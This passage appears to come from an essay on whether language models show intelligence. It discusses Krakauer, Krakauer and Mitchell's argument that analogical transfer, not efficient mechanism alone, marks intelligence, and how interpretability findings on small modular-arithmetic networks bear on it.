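Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, think that even a good mechanism is not enough for intelligence. A calculator contains efficient methods for many problems but cannot connect them, whereas people extend one idea to new cases by analogy. For example, physicists have used the inverse square law for gravity, electric charge, sound and light. Krakauer and colleagues wrote that nobody had shown language models do this. Their objection is about how a system solves problems, so high test scores cannot answer it, but studies of a model's inner workings might. The objection clearly applies to the small networks, because researchers discovered that multiplying on a clock can be a form of adding on a clock, but neither the network that adds nor the one that multiplies contains anything that connects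 the two.
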